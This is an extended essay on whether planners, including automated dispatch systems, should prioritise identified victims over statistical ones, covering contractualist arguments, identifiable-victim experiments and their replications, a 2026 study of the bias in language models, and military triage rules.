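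It may even be impossible to say which miner the safety work would have saved. Hare (2012), in *Obligations to Merely Statistical People*, starts from wrongs that have a particular victim, such as ignoring your SOS. Leaving Jones in the shaft would be a wrong of this kind, but skipping the safety work may not be, because if rockfalls are truly random there may be no fact about who would have lived in a safer mine. The company can still have a strong duty to do the work. All hundred miners can object to working under a dangerous roof, and their deaths are just as bad even if nobody can match each one to a missing roof bolt. If some wrongs have no particular victim, being able to name the person wronged is a poor test of how serious a wrong is.

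### Glass boxes and a thousand miners

Rüger's main objection to Frick involves a villain who holds twenty-six hostages in separate boxes, one made of ordinary glass and the rest of extra-heavy glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other twenty-five, leaving those hostages with permanent scars that reduce the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, every contractualist will tell you to save her.

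If the boxes are opaque, neither you nor the hostages know who is where. Each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. If the villain shoots at that box, each hostage's expected value is 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62. If he shoots at the others, it is about 9.52. Killing one person is now better ex ante for everybody, so Frick must recommend it, even though somebody is in the ordinary box whether or not you can see who it is.

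A better sensor is a planner's equivalent of clear glass, so commanders could avoid a duty to identified people by not looking. Frick offers a partial answer in his discussion of a vaccine that will fail in children with an undetected gene. He allows doctors to go ahead without a very expensive test because there are justifiable limits to what they must spend on finding out more. This implies that doctors would need a good reason to refuse a cheap test, just as a planner would need one for not sending a spare drone to look.

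Frick himself considers a mine with a thousand other miners. The safety work would then save twenty lives on average, but each miner would still have only a 2% chance of being saved by it, so Jones's claim would still be the strongest. Here, Frick says, ex ante contractualism "goes too far". He adds another principle, about people's well-being in general, so that "a much greater loss of life" can outweigh Jones's claim. He accepts that at some number of expected deaths, which could be more or fewer than twenty, the company ought to let Jones die. In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) similarly thinks that ex ante contractualism captures many intuitions about when to help the people most at risk and when to help the greater number, but may not be able to capture them all.

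Francis imagines a lottery that will pick eight hundred of eight million New Yorkers to die. You can save either those eight hundred or one Californian, Ted. Each New Yorker's risk is one in ten thousand, so on a pure ex ante view you should save Ted. Francis thinks this conclusion is surely false, and also that the principle Frick adds as a remedy makes Frick's own theory redundant. That principle must allow many deaths to outweigh one death without allowing many headaches to do so. Any principle that could do that would already settle whether to save Ted, without reference to individual complaints.

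That last step doesn't follow, because individual complaints could still affect how many extra lives it takes to outweigh an identified person. Frick's examples suggest that two are not enough and that twenty probably are, but he doesn't say how to narrow that range. His concession still rules out a hard constraint against leaving Jones, which would require the planner to rescue him however many other people died as a result.

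Francis proposes a different account, in which the harm at stake determines whether a claim counts and the expected loss determines how much it counts. A small risk of death can be weighed against a certain death because the harm is the same. At the mine, all hundred claims count, and together they amount to two expected deaths against Jones's one, so the company should do the safety work. A headache is too minor a harm to count against a death, so no number of headaches can outweigh Jones's claim. When there are lives on both sides, this account gives the same answer as a planner that counts expected lives, although Francis notes that some limited priority for identified people could be added.

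The account has a drawback too, because it lets many trivial harms outweigh a single death when the risk of that death is spread thinly enough. If one random Californian will die unless everyone in Texas gets a migraine, and there are enough Texans, Francis would spare them and let the Californian die. In defence, Francis estimates that pollution from making in-flight entertainment systems might cause 100 to 330 deaths a year, and it is far from obvious that we should stop making them.

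### Concentrated risk

Jones's claim may be special because the whole danger falls on him. Reasonable people can disagree about whether identified victims should come first, as the title of Daniels's *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* suggests.

Otsuka tests whether it matters how widely a danger is spread, using a series of cases that Steuwer retells. A comet carrying a deadly pathogen is approaching, and each method of stopping it has a side effect. One method will cause a man in Florida to lose his leg. Another will release dust over California that kills exactly one of its forty million residents, a person with a genetic predisposition whom nobody can identify in time. Each Californian's risk is one in forty million, which is trivial by everyday standards, but Otsuka thinks the man in Florida should lose his leg. He thinks the same when a giant roulette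 wheel picks the Californian at random. If he is right, spreading a danger over many people does not make a death easier to justify, and the fact that Jones bears the whole danger himself does not strengthen his claim.

Steuwer agrees about the dust case but not about the wheel case. In the dust case, one particular Californian is already certain to die, though no one knows who. In the wheel case, every Californian has an excellent chance of surviving, and whoever dies is just unlucky. Steuwer compares this to a fair lottery, whose losers have less to complain about than people who never had a chance of winning.

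Under Steuwer's distinction, the answer depends on how miners die in the mine. If existing dust is certain to kill two particular miners with an undetected lung weakness, those two are as doomed as Jones, and they outnumber him. If the danger is random rockfall, the victims are luckless and Jones comes first. A planner could rarely apply this distinction, because it would estimate the same 2% risk whether the rockfall was truly random or the engineers just didn't know enough to predict it.

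Another of Steuwer's cases comes from the writer Anatol Rapoport, who presented it as a true story from the Second World War but could not vouch for it. At an Allied air base in the Pacific, pilots had a 25% chance of surviving their missions. If half of them had flown one-way missions, carrying extra bombs instead of fuel for the return, the other half could have stayed safe. Survival would have risen to 50%, but the base rejected the plan. Steuwer takes this as evidence that people object to dooming anyone.

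Nir Eyal, in his chapter of the 2015 collection, suggests instead that people are troubled because the commanders would be killing their own pilots. Eyal doubts that concentrated risk is important. He defends the reasoning behind a debunked story in which Churchill let German bombers destroy Coventry to protect an intelligence source and reduce the overall death toll. Steuwer replies that the one-way missions would be just as objectionable if saboteurs had drained the fuel and the commanders could still call the planes back.

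Even if Steuwer is right about the saboteurs, the commanders would be sending men on a mission they knew would kill them. The mining company has not sent Jones anywhere since the accident, so the pilots' case supports him only weakly. Jones does have a stronger claim than any one of his hundred colleagues, because he has fifty times as much at stake. But showing that his claim is stronger than all of theirs together requires explaining why their claims can't be added together, and the concentration of the harm on one person doesn't explain that by itself.

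### Uncertainty that expected value already counts

Some of the sympathy for Jones may come from caution about uncertain benefits. Rescuers know where he is, whereas safety work can fail, and the mine might close before the work does any good. Expected value already includes this uncertainty. If engineers think the safety work has a 40% chance of cutting the risk as planned and will otherwise achieve nothing, its expected value drops from 2 lives to 0.8, and the planner rescues Jones even without a rescue duty. A designer who then gives Jones extra weight because his rescue is "more certain" counts the same uncertainty twice.

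A variation on the mine case separates doubt about how many lives will be saved from priority for an identified person. Suppose the safety work is certain to save exactly two of the hundred miners, though nobody can say which two. Anyone who would still rescue Jones is giving priority to an identified person. Frick would still rescue him, because each miner still has a 2% chance of being saved by the safety work.

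Rescues are uncertain as well. Rüger quotes Fried's remark that "no conduct, judged ex ante, is certain to harm others", since even a gun pointed at someone's head may misfire. Jones would almost certainly die if left, but digging might not save him. He can therefore claim only the amount by which a rescue would improve his chance of survival, which is 0.30 for the casualty in the helicopter example.

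Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, argues that uncertainty about whether there is anybody to save deserves separate treatment from other kinds of uncertainty. Suppose you must either shoot at someone with a revolver that has one bullet in its six chambers, or destroy an opaque box that has a one in six chance of containing a person. The expected loss is one sixth of a life either way. Zameska thinks an ex post contractualist should destroy the box, because contractualists owe justification only to actual people, and if the box is empty, firing the gun would put a real person at risk to save nobody. On this view, being identified matters because it shows that a person exists, so the argument gives only a limited defence of favouring identified people.

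The argument does little for Jones. His hundred colleagues certainly exist, though the safety work might not save any of them. As Zameska says, philosophers usually stipulate that the statistical deaths will happen, in which case the victims are certainly real. Zameska also admits that if the box had a one in six chance of containing a hundred people, the argument would seem to require destroying it, and attributes this to contractualism's general trouble with numbers.

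For a machine, the argument could even work against the identified person, because a warm shape on an infrared camera may be an animal or a smouldering tyre. The planner then can't tell who, if anyone, is on the hillside, while the patients at the clinics may already be in their beds.

### Choosing before anyone is trapped

Imagine that all 101 miners choose a policy before the accident, knowing that one of them will be trapped and that each is equally likely to be that one. If the company's policy is to rescue, the trapped miner lives and the others keep their 3% risk. If its policy is to do the safety work, the trapped miner dies and the others face a 1% risk. Each miner's overall risk of death is:

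$$\text{Rescue: } \frac{100}{101}\times 0.03 \approx 2.97\%$$

$$\text{Safety work: } \frac{1}{101}\times 1 + \frac{100}{101}\times 0.01 \approx 1.98\%$$

If the miners care only about surviving, each of them, including Jones, will choose the safety work. Because that choice is best for each miner individually, nobody has to add up different people's claims to justify it. Francis credits Otsuka with observing that even people who think numbers never count might be able to use this reasoning to justify a government policy of saving the greater expected number.

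The agreement depends on the miners having similar jobs. A miner prefers the rescue policy if their own chance of being the one trapped is above about 1 in 51. Someone who works in the deepest gallery might well have a higher chance than that, and a clerk at the surface would have a far lower one. Pilots who fly over enemy territory and the ground crew who service their aircraft would disagree for the same reason.

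Frick's more basic objection rests on what he calls the Decomposition Test, which requires each action to be justifiable to everyone at the time someone performs it. A policy of randomly picking a few people for dangerous medical experiments might improve everyone's prospects in advance, but that would not justify experimenting on the people picked, who by then have an overwhelming complaint. Jones could make the same complaint. He never agreed to anything, and the odds he would once have accepted no longer apply to him.

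The comparison with experiments is imperfect, because experimenters harm the people they pick, while the company would only be failing to save Jones. But the case of the wartime pilots suggests that being certain to die matters to people even when a lottery that had improved their odds selected them. Before the draw, every pilot would have had a better chance of survival under the plan for one-way missions, but if Rapoport's story is true, the plan was still not adopted.

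Judging claims ex ante also makes the outcome depend heavily on when the decision is made. Verweij describes a health service that sets aside money for expensive life-saving treatment over the coming period. People who are already ill when it decides have strong claims, whereas those who fall ill the following week had only a small risk at the time. They would go without treatment because they fell ill after the decision, which Verweij calls highly arbitrary, if not unfair. Similarly, ex ante reasoning may well favour the rule that saves the most lives when a planner's designers write it, but favour the casualty once the planner has found one. Under Frick's test, the claims at that later moment determine what the planner should do.

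### When the chooser is a machine

Arguments about the people in danger apply whether a manager or a program makes the choice. Either way, Jones has just as much to lose, the later victims are just as real, and the miners' odds before the accident are the same.

A program could also carry out Frick's comparison, by looking for the largest individual stake instead of the largest sum. In the helicopter example, the casualty stands to gain 0.30, each of the fifty clinic patients stands to gain 0.01, and each crew member stands to lose 0.05. The casualty has the largest stake, so the program would divert the helicopter. But it would do the same if each of the two crew members faced a 29% risk, because 0.29 is still less than 0.30. On average, the flight would then lose 0.28 more lives than it saved, even before counting the blood. A designer following Frick would have to include the limit on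 numbers that he concedes.

Other arguments depend on the chooser being human. A manager who can hear Jones and walks away may seem callous, and may find it hard to live with the decision. Verweij's own defence of mine rescues appeals to solidarity, which members of a community feel and show for each other. Jones's brother could reasonably put him first, but a planner has no such ties and is in the position of Steuwer's impartial third party. Steuwer thinks that people who face a tiny risk should not save themselves if someone else would lose a leg as a result, and so cannot complain when a third party, who has even less reason to favour them, doesn't save them either.

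Contractualism lies between these groups. Zameska describes it as based on the value of a relationship in which people recognise one another and can justify their actions to each other. Software cannot take part in such a relationship, so the planner owes Jones no justification, but the people who design and deploy it owe one to him and to the other miners. They make most of their decisions before anyone is trapped, so the choice before the accident is a better guide for them than for a manager who learns about Jones before deciding. But if an operator has to approve each mission and can see the casualty on a screen, that operator is in the same position as the manager when confirming a plan that leaves the casualty there.

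## Experiments with named victims, on people and on language models

An operator who watches a casualty on a screen will probably feel more for that person than for fifty clinic patients in a table of survival estimates. Psychologists call the tendency to give more help to a specific victim than to unspecified ones in equal need the identifiable victim effect. Some of the rule of rescue's appeal may come from this effect, so a designer should know how stable it is. Language models may also have learned it from human writing. A planner built on such a model could favour identified people even if nobody had written a rescue duty into it.

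### What people give

People who give more to a child whose name and photograph they have seen than to an anonymous one may be responding to her age or face rather than to her having been picked out. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, avoided this problem with a lottery. They gave students at Carnegie Mellon University $10 each in tokens and had them draw cards, half of which meant losing the money. Each student who kept the $10 could share it with one of the losers, known only by a number. Some students drew the loser's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards.

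In this experiment with 76 students, the average gift was $3.42 when the number came first and $2.12 when it came afterwards. Roughly the same share of each group gave nothing (15% and 19%), but 46% of the first group gave at least half their money, compared with 19% of the second.

A second experiment involved 234 people in public places around Pittsburgh who had just earned $5 for filling in a survey. They read a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a housing charity, about four families in need of a home. In one version the charity had already chosen the family that would get the next house, and in the other it was about to choose. Neither version identified the family. People gave an average of $2.93 when the charity had already chosen and $2.33 when it had not.

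These two experiments come closest to what a planner's sensors do. Like a number drawn from the bag, a warm shape on an infrared camera singles someone out, but the operator learns almost nothing else about them.

Identifying victims may increase help only when there is a single victim. In 2005 Kogut and Ritov asked a little over a hundred students at the Hebrew University what they would give towards an expensive drug for either one sick child or a group of eight. Only some students saw names, ages and photographs. Identification raised the offers for the single child but not for the group, according to *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024). This interaction accounted for about 6% of the variation in offers not explained by other factors, and a further study with real money gave similar results. A planner that copied the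 pattern would give a lone identified casualty extra priority but withdraw it if seven more were found with him, which no defender of the rule of rescue wants. Rescuers don't always follow the pattern either, as the effort to save 33 miners at Copiapó showed.

The best-known experiments concern Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 121 people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 to complete a survey, then gave them a request from Save the Children. One version had a picture and short description of Rokia, and the other had figures on the millions of people short of food in four African countries. Half the participants first read a short passage about the identifiable victim effect, which used Jessica McClure as the example.

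People who had not read the passage about the effect gave $2.83 to Rokia and $1.17 to the statistical victims. Those who had read it gave $1.36 and $1.26. Teaching people about the effect made their giving more consistent, but only because they gave less to Rokia.

Other ways of making people think had similar results. In another experiment, with 159 people, those who saw Rokia's story alone gave an average of $2.38, and those who saw it with the statistics gave $1.43. In a third, people who had just done arithmetic problems gave less to Rokia than people who had answered questions about their feelings. The two groups' gifts to the statistical victims did not differ significantly.

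Small and colleagues argue that there is no "correct" value of a life, so the bias is only that people care inconsistently, not that they give Rokia too much. They also suggest that sympathy for one child may be worth its distortions if it brings in money that nobody would otherwise have given. That defence works for charities but not for a planner on a given day, because sympathy for the casualty on the hillside won't add a helicopter to the fleet.

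### Larger studies and weaker effects

Researchers often compare results like these using Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the individual answers:

$$d = \frac{M_{\text{identified}} - M_{\text{statistical}}}{s}$$

Each *M* is the average gift to one kind of victim, and *s* is the standard deviation pooled across the two groups. In the token experiment, the averages differed by $1.30 and *s* was about $2.19, so *d* was about 0.59. For the Habitat letter, *d* was about 0.26. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

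In 2016 Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying victims and giving, which corresponds to a *d* of about 0.10. The correlation was 0.10 for a single identified victim and close to zero for identified groups. It was also close to zero in the largest studies, including one with 12,802 participants, where it was 0.004.

Maier and colleagues then repeated the Rokia experiment with a large sample and a plan registered in advance, and found no effect. Identification explained 0.0% of the variation in donations, and at most 0.3% within the margin of error. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists the result as a failure to replicate. Maier and colleagues also reanalysed Lee and Feeley's data to adjust for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more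 often than negative ones. The average correlation fell to 0.002.

The replication of Kogut and Ritov's experiment had a similar result. Majumder and colleagues recruited 2,003 Americans online and analysed the answers of 1,835. People offered about as much for an unidentified child as for an identified one, and about as much for one child as for eight. They offered less when the identified children were Russian than when they were American (*d* = 0.24), so nationality affected their offers more than identification did.

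Both replications used imaginary money, whereas the people who read about Rokia in the original experiment had real dollar bills. Majumder and colleagues also capped offers at $5, which Kogut and Ritov had not done. The average offer was about $3, and in one condition 36% of people offered the maximum, so the cap could have hidden some of the difference. The photographs were also slightly distorted. These differences could explain why a replication missed a small effect, but they are a less convincing explanation for missing one as large as the original studies found.

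Other recent work is mixed. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis covering 13,259 people, supports part of the older picture, reporting that help declines as the group of victims grows. But *The elusive power of the individual victim* describes appeals built around one victim that did no better than appeals built around many. In most of the experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, identifying a child strengthened people's feelings but not their willingness to give. In one of them, a personal letter from the parents of a child with cancer lowered willingness to give. Mood also matters. In Sabato and Kogut's *Happy to help—if it's not too sad* (2021), people put in a bad mood beforehand gave more to identified victims, while those put in a good mood showed no such preference.

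So the effect on donations is probably small on average, and may be close to zero when no real money is at stake. Neither replication retested the token lottery, which is the purest test of identification, although its sample was small. Giving a few dollars to charity is also very different from leaving someone to die, and the $700,000 sent to Jessica McClure's family shows that some cases move people a great deal. But a designer who wanted to weight casualties' lives according to people's feelings would struggle to find a consistent figure to use.

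### Sixteen language models

In the spring of 2026, Raiyan ran ten experiments of this kind on 16 language models from nine organisations and collected 51,955 usable answers (*Narrative over Numbers*, 2026). In the basic version, Raiyan told the model that it had earned $5 for a survey and could donate any of it to Save the Children, then either described a named child, such as Rokia, or gave figures on the food shortages. The model chose a whole-dollar donation from $0 to $5 and rated how upsetting and touching it found the situation.

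The models gave an average of $4.06 to the named child and $3.79 to the statistical victims, a pooled *d* of 0.223. Behind that modest average, they differed enormously. These are eight of the sixteen:

| Model | Named child | Statistical victims | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 |
| LLaMA 3 70B Instruct | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 |
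| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

A negative *d* means that the model gave more to the statistical victims. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 could be chance.

The pooled effect in the models is about the same size as the effect Lee and Feeley found in people for single victims. Raiyan calls it about twice as large, but that compares it with Lee and Feeley's 0.10, which is a correlation equivalent to a *d* of about 0.20. If Maier and colleagues' correction is right and the human effect is close to zero, the models may have learned a preference that is stronger in charity appeals and news stories than in the people who read them.

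The 0.223 figure is questionable. An appendix splits the results of the basic experiment by temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and reports a *d* of 0.243 at the low setting and 0.096 at the higher one. About three-quarters of the answers came from the higher setting, so an average weighted by answers would be nearer 0.13.

Changing the temperature reversed the preference of some models. GPT-5.2 favoured the named child at the low setting (0.44) and the statistical victims at the higher one (−1.57). GPT-OSS-120B did the opposite, moving from −0.39 to 2.64. These reversals make it hard to accept the explanation that models with negative scores have a utilitarian outlook, since an outlook should not depend on how much randomness is allowed in a model's output.

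The second stage of training may strengthen the effect. Developers first train a model to predict text, then usually train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. LLaMA 3 70B had a *d* of 0.47 before this further training and 1.38 after it. Raiyan treats the increase as evidence that people reward sympathetic answers during training, but acknowledges that the two versions may differ in other ways. The increase also comes from only one pair of models. In the other pair, the smaller LLaMA 3 models, the version with further training gave $5 every time, and the version without it often failed to produce a usable answer.

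Models also favour victims outside charity appeals. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested whether models rate a person's moral character more highly if that person is a victim. They generally did so at least as much as people do. On a nine-point scale, DeepSeek V3.1 rated victims 0.5 points higher, close to the human result, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated them 1.9 points higher.

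### Prompts that widen or close the gap

Asking a language model to reason step by step usually makes it better at mathematics and logic, and people who stop to think tend to give less to Rokia. So Raiyan expected reasoning to shrink the effect. It grew instead, from 0.15 to 0.41, in an experiment with 8,238 answers:

| What the prompt asked the model to think about | Named child | Statistical victims | *d* |
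|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning requested | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| The situation and the best use of the money, step by step | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| The victims' feelings and daily life | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Lives saved per dollar and total welfare | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

The step-by-step prompt asked the model to consider how many people a donation could help and how to use charitable money most effectively, yet the named child gained 26 cents and the statistical victims gained one cent. Raiyan suggests that each sympathetic sentence a model writes makes the next one more sympathetic, but has not yet checked this against the reasoning the models produced.

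Only the last prompt, an instruction to maximise welfare, removed the effect. It did so mainly by increasing gifts to the statistical victims, which rose by 40 cents, while gifts to the named child rose by 15. This is a better result than the one with people, who became consistent by giving less. Even with an average effect near zero, some models may have favoured the child and others the crowd.

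Telling the models about the bias did not help. They nearly always recognised the identifiable victim effect when asked directly, but after reading the passage about Jessica McClure they gave as much to the named child as before and 18 cents less to the statistical victims. Raiyan likens this to the human result, although people gave less to Rokia instead. The effect was still 0.27 when the models were told in a blunter prompt that the preference was irrational and that they should be consistent and put resources where they would do most good.

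Gifts to the named child were also 51 cents higher when the prompt began with a few questions about feelings, on words such as "baby" and "home", than when it began with a few arithmetic problems. Adding a child's age to a bare description raised gifts by 38 cents, but adding her sex, name and home city lowered them again, and only a full life story brought them back up. When the request concerned a child in hospital instead of a food crisis, the effect size *d* was between 0.99 and 1.26, about five times the headline figure. An American child in that experiment received $4.08 on average and a Malian child $3.80.

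The models did not offer more money when there were more victims. They offered $3.29 for one hungry child and $2.38 for three million. They offered $3.59 for eight sick children with full life stories and $3.60 for one such child. Unlike the students in Kogut and Ritov's experiment, the models responded at least as strongly to identifying details about eight children as about one.

The models were answering questions about imaginary money and had no real money to give. The five-dollar limit also distorts *d*, which divides the difference in average donations by their spread. A model that always gives the maximum scores zero whatever its preferences. If it always gives the maximum to the named child and slightly less to the others, it can get a very large score because its donations hardly vary. LLaMA 3 70B Instruct reached 6.37 in this way under the step-by-step prompt. Developers have since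 released newer models, which may behave differently. The experiments also mostly compare a story with a set of figures, so they measure the effect of a narrative more than the effect of singling out one person.

### A planner with an unwritten rescue rule

The dispatch planners described earlier are unlikely to have this problem because they have no field for a person's life story. A language model is more likely to have it, because it would be useful in a command post for reading radio messages and free-text reports, which contain such stories.

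One of Raiyan's experiments resembles a planner's choice. Models divided $5 among Rokia, a general fund for the millions affected by the food crisis, and themselves. On average, they gave Rokia $2.47 and the fund $1.28, a ratio of about 1.9 to 1. When models in the same experiment saw only one request at a time, they gave Rokia an average of $2.94 and the fund $2.78, a ratio of about 1.06 to 1.

As an illustration, suppose a model weighed lives as these models divided dollars, and was planning for the helicopter with no crew aboard. If it assessed each request separately, the casualty's 0.30 would count as 0.32, less than the blood's 0.50, and the helicopter would not divert. If it compared the requests side by side, the casualty's 0.30 would count as 0.58, and the helicopter would divert. Changing only the layout of the prompt could therefore reverse the decision, even though the patients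 and their chances stayed the same. Donations are not weights on lives, so these figures can't predict what any real planner would do.

An unwritten rule is also hard to combine with a written one. If designers gave the casualty NICE's highest severity weight of 1.7, without knowing that the model already applied a weight of 1.9, the combined weight would be about 3.2. A 30% chance of survival would then count for almost a whole life, while the planner's log would record only the 1.7.

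Before deploying the system, designers can test for such a rule by giving the model pairs of reports with identical survival estimates, one with a name and a story and one without, and checking whether its ranking changes. They would have to run the test at the temperature and with the exact prompt they intend to use, because both strongly affected Raiyan's results, and repeat it whenever they change the model. It would probably be safer to have the language model only extract the facts from each report and let a conventional optimiser do the ranking. The model could still bias its estimate of a casualty's chances because the report was moving, so designers would need to test the extracted numbers in the same way.

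A prompt about lives saved removed the average effect, but it is a poor remedy for designers who want a limited rescue duty, because it instructs the model to ignore identity altogether. Designers could also train a model to adopt chosen triage values.

### The debunking argument

A critic could argue that people's belief in the rule of rescue is no evidence that the rule is right. On this view, people believe in the rule because they sympathise more with identified victims, and that sympathy depends on photographs, moods and nationality, which have no bearing on whom we ought to save. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it challenges a belief by explaining where it came from.

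The debunking argument works only if the identifiable victim effect is real. If Maier and colleagues are right that identifying a victim hardly changes what people give, the effect is a poor explanation of why so many people think a mining company should rescue Jones. The failed replications therefore weaken both the debunking argument and the intuition.

Even if the effect is real, the argument would only remove one reason for believing in the rule. It would not show that the rule is false, since a belief with a disreputable origin can still be true. Frick's case for rescuing Jones depends on how much each miner has to lose, not on anyone's feelings for him. Frick does start from the judgement that saving Ann from certain death comes before cutting Bob's risk by two percentage points, and a critic may suspect that sympathy influences this judgement too. But the Rokia experiments can't confirm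 that suspicion, because they don't compare a certain death with a small risk.

Even the token lottery result may have a defensible explanation. Before a student drew a number, each of about five losers had roughly a one-in-five chance of receiving that student's gift. Afterwards, one of them was certain to receive it. The total expected benefit was the same, but it was now concentrated on one person, which on an ex ante view strengthens that person's claim. Small and Loewenstein designed the experiment to isolate identification, but the students may have been responding partly to this concentration. If so, the result would fit Frick's theory as well as it fits a bias.

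The debunking argument would be more damaging if it were about numbers. Majumder and colleagues point out that offering the same amount for eight dying children as for one is odd, whatever the effect of names and pictures. If people barely register the difference between one death and eight, their feeling that Jones should come before two later victims may partly come from failing to register the second victim. That is a reason to distrust the intuition that two deaths are too few to outweigh Jones's and twenty are probably enough, though it wouldn't refute Frick's argument that claims do not add up.

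A donor can treat identified and statistical victims consistently by giving more to the statistical ones, but a planner with one helicopter can give flights to one group only by taking them from another. If there is no good reason to favour the identified person, consistency means using the helicopter to deliver the blood.

The experiments do more to weaken defences that rely on sympathy for identified victims. McKie and Richardson argued that rescues reassure people that their community values life. If that sympathy is weak and changeable, this benefit may be smaller than they supposed. It could still be considerable, because people may take comfort from knowing that someone would come for them, regardless of what they would give to a stranger. The donation experiments did not measure that comfort.

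## Battlefield triage and the one-hour evacuation standard

Military surgeons sometimes have to leave an identified person to die. After a large attack, the wounded may need more operations than one team can perform, so the team has to choose among people it can see and may know by name. The rule of rescue is little help with that choice, because all the wounded are identified people.

### Sorting five casualties

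*Ethical Implications of Military Medicine in Large Scale Combat Operations* (Butler, 2026) lists the four triage categories in the US Army's medical manual. Suppose an explosion wounds five soldiers near a surgical team with one operating table.

| Category | Meaning | Casualties in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Needs care at once to save life, limb or eyesight | Two soldiers bleeding inside the abdomen. Each has a 90% chance with a one-hour operation in the next two hours, and will die without it |
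| Delayed | Can wait at little extra risk after emergency treatment | A soldier with a broken thigh |
| Minimal | Needs limited treatment and can soon return to duty | A soldier with a gashed forearm |
| Expectant | Only complicated and prolonged treatment would improve the chance of survival | A soldier with severe burns and a chest wound, who has a 30% chance with a three-hour operation that starts now, and will die without it |

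Operating on the two bleeding soldiers, one after the other, saves 1.80 lives on average. Operating on the burned soldier saves 0.30 on average, and the other two die. So the team operates on the two and gives the burned soldier pain relief, withholding surgery that might have saved him even though he is lying in front of them.

Comparing individual claims, as Frick does, leads to the same decision, because each bleeding soldier stands to gain 0.90 and the burned soldier only 0.30. The two methods would lead to different decisions if the burned soldier's chance were 95%. His claim would then be the strongest, but a team that wanted the most survivors would still operate on the other two.

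Seelig, Orzechowski and Steger (2026), in *Ethical aspects of triage in civil and military contexts*, interviewed 14 military and 12 civilian doctors in Germany, who mostly justified triage by the number of survivors. One military doctor said it was a different kind of stress to treat someone who wore the same uniform and had recently eaten with you. The sample is too small to represent the profession, but these doctors had every reason to feel the urge to rescue a particular person, and they did not think it should decide who gets treated.

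The expectant label depends on who else is waiting. If the burned soldier were the only casualty, the team would operate on him. According to Iserson and Moskop's *Triage in Medicine* (2007), ordinary emergency departments, which usually have enough staff and equipment, treat the sickest patient first, whereas modern armies aim for the best possible outcomes. A planner therefore has to reassess the label whenever another casualty or surgical team arrives.

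### What the Geneva Convention allows

Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949 states that "only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment". It bans adverse distinctions based on sex, race, nationality, religion, political opinions or similar criteria, and it forbids armies to wilfully leave the wounded without care. Article 15 adds a duty to search for and collect the wounded without delay.

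*Caring for Compatriots*, by the ethicist Michael Gross, quotes the Red Cross commentary on Article 12, which requires each side to treat wounded enemies as it would its own wounded. Under the commentary, doctors overwhelmed by casualties from both sides should start with the patients for whom delay might be fatal or harmful. A casebook from the International Committee of the Red Cross likewise allows doctors to prioritize patients for medical reasons but not by nationality.

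The expectant category fits this rule awkwardly. Delay is fatal for the burned soldier too, so urgency alone would not put him last. Armies can defend the category by counting a patient's chance of benefiting as a medical reason. This reading seems sensible, because otherwise surgeons might have to spend three hours on the patient they were least likely to save while two others died.

On this reading, a planner may maximise expected survivors, but Article 12 limits how it can weigh their lives. The planner could not give an American life more weight than an Iraqi one, or give extra weight to a soldier who will soon be fit to fight.

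Nationality can still affect the result through the survival estimates. Gross describes how American casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan went to advanced hospitals in Germany or the United States, while allied local soldiers had to rely on a poor local health system. Surgeons did not give the local soldiers the same reconstructive operations, for example, because those soldiers had no access to sophisticated artificial limbs. A planner that predicted outcomes accurately would reproduce this difference even if it had no field for nationality.

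### Treating the lightly wounded first

Some military writers would reverse the usual order in a large war. Under reverse triage, medics first treat the people who can return to fighting soonest, while those with life-threatening wounds wait. As Butler summarises the argument for it, winning the war as fast as possible is the best way to heal the most people. Hurst and Ray (2024) think an enemy that can keep aircraft away may force medics into reverse triage by slowing both evacuation and resupply.

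Documented cases of reverse triage are rare. The German army used it in the Second World War to get lightly wounded men back to their units, and there is one report of it from the Falklands conflict. It does not appear in US military doctrine.

The best-known case is the British decision in 1943 about how to use penicillin. Howie, then a deputy director of army pathology, gives a first-hand account in *Gonorrhoea a question of tactics* (1979). Soldiers in North Africa who were due to lead the invasion of Sicily and Italy had caught a drug-resistant strain of gonorrhoea and were missing their training. Penicillin would almost certainly cure them, but the army had very little.

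Howard Florey and Hugh Cairns, who were studying how to use penicillin on war wounds, objected that treating gonorrhoea would teach them nothing new. They also warned that members of Parliament would read out letters from the relatives of wounded men who had gone without the drug. The question went to Downing Street and came back with a note in green ink that penicillin "must be used to the best military advantage". Officials took the note to be Winston Churchill's. The general in charge gave the penicillin to the assault troops, and Howie knew of no political repercussions.

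Later versions describe a starker choice. *Whose side are you on?* describes American doctors passing over seriously wounded men to treat soldiers with venereal disease, and Gross dates the episode to 1942. In Howie's account, though, the main competing use was research, so many of the people who stood to lose from the decision were soldiers who had not yet been wounded. Howie was writing from memory 36 years later and could not find the file, but he had attended the meetings.

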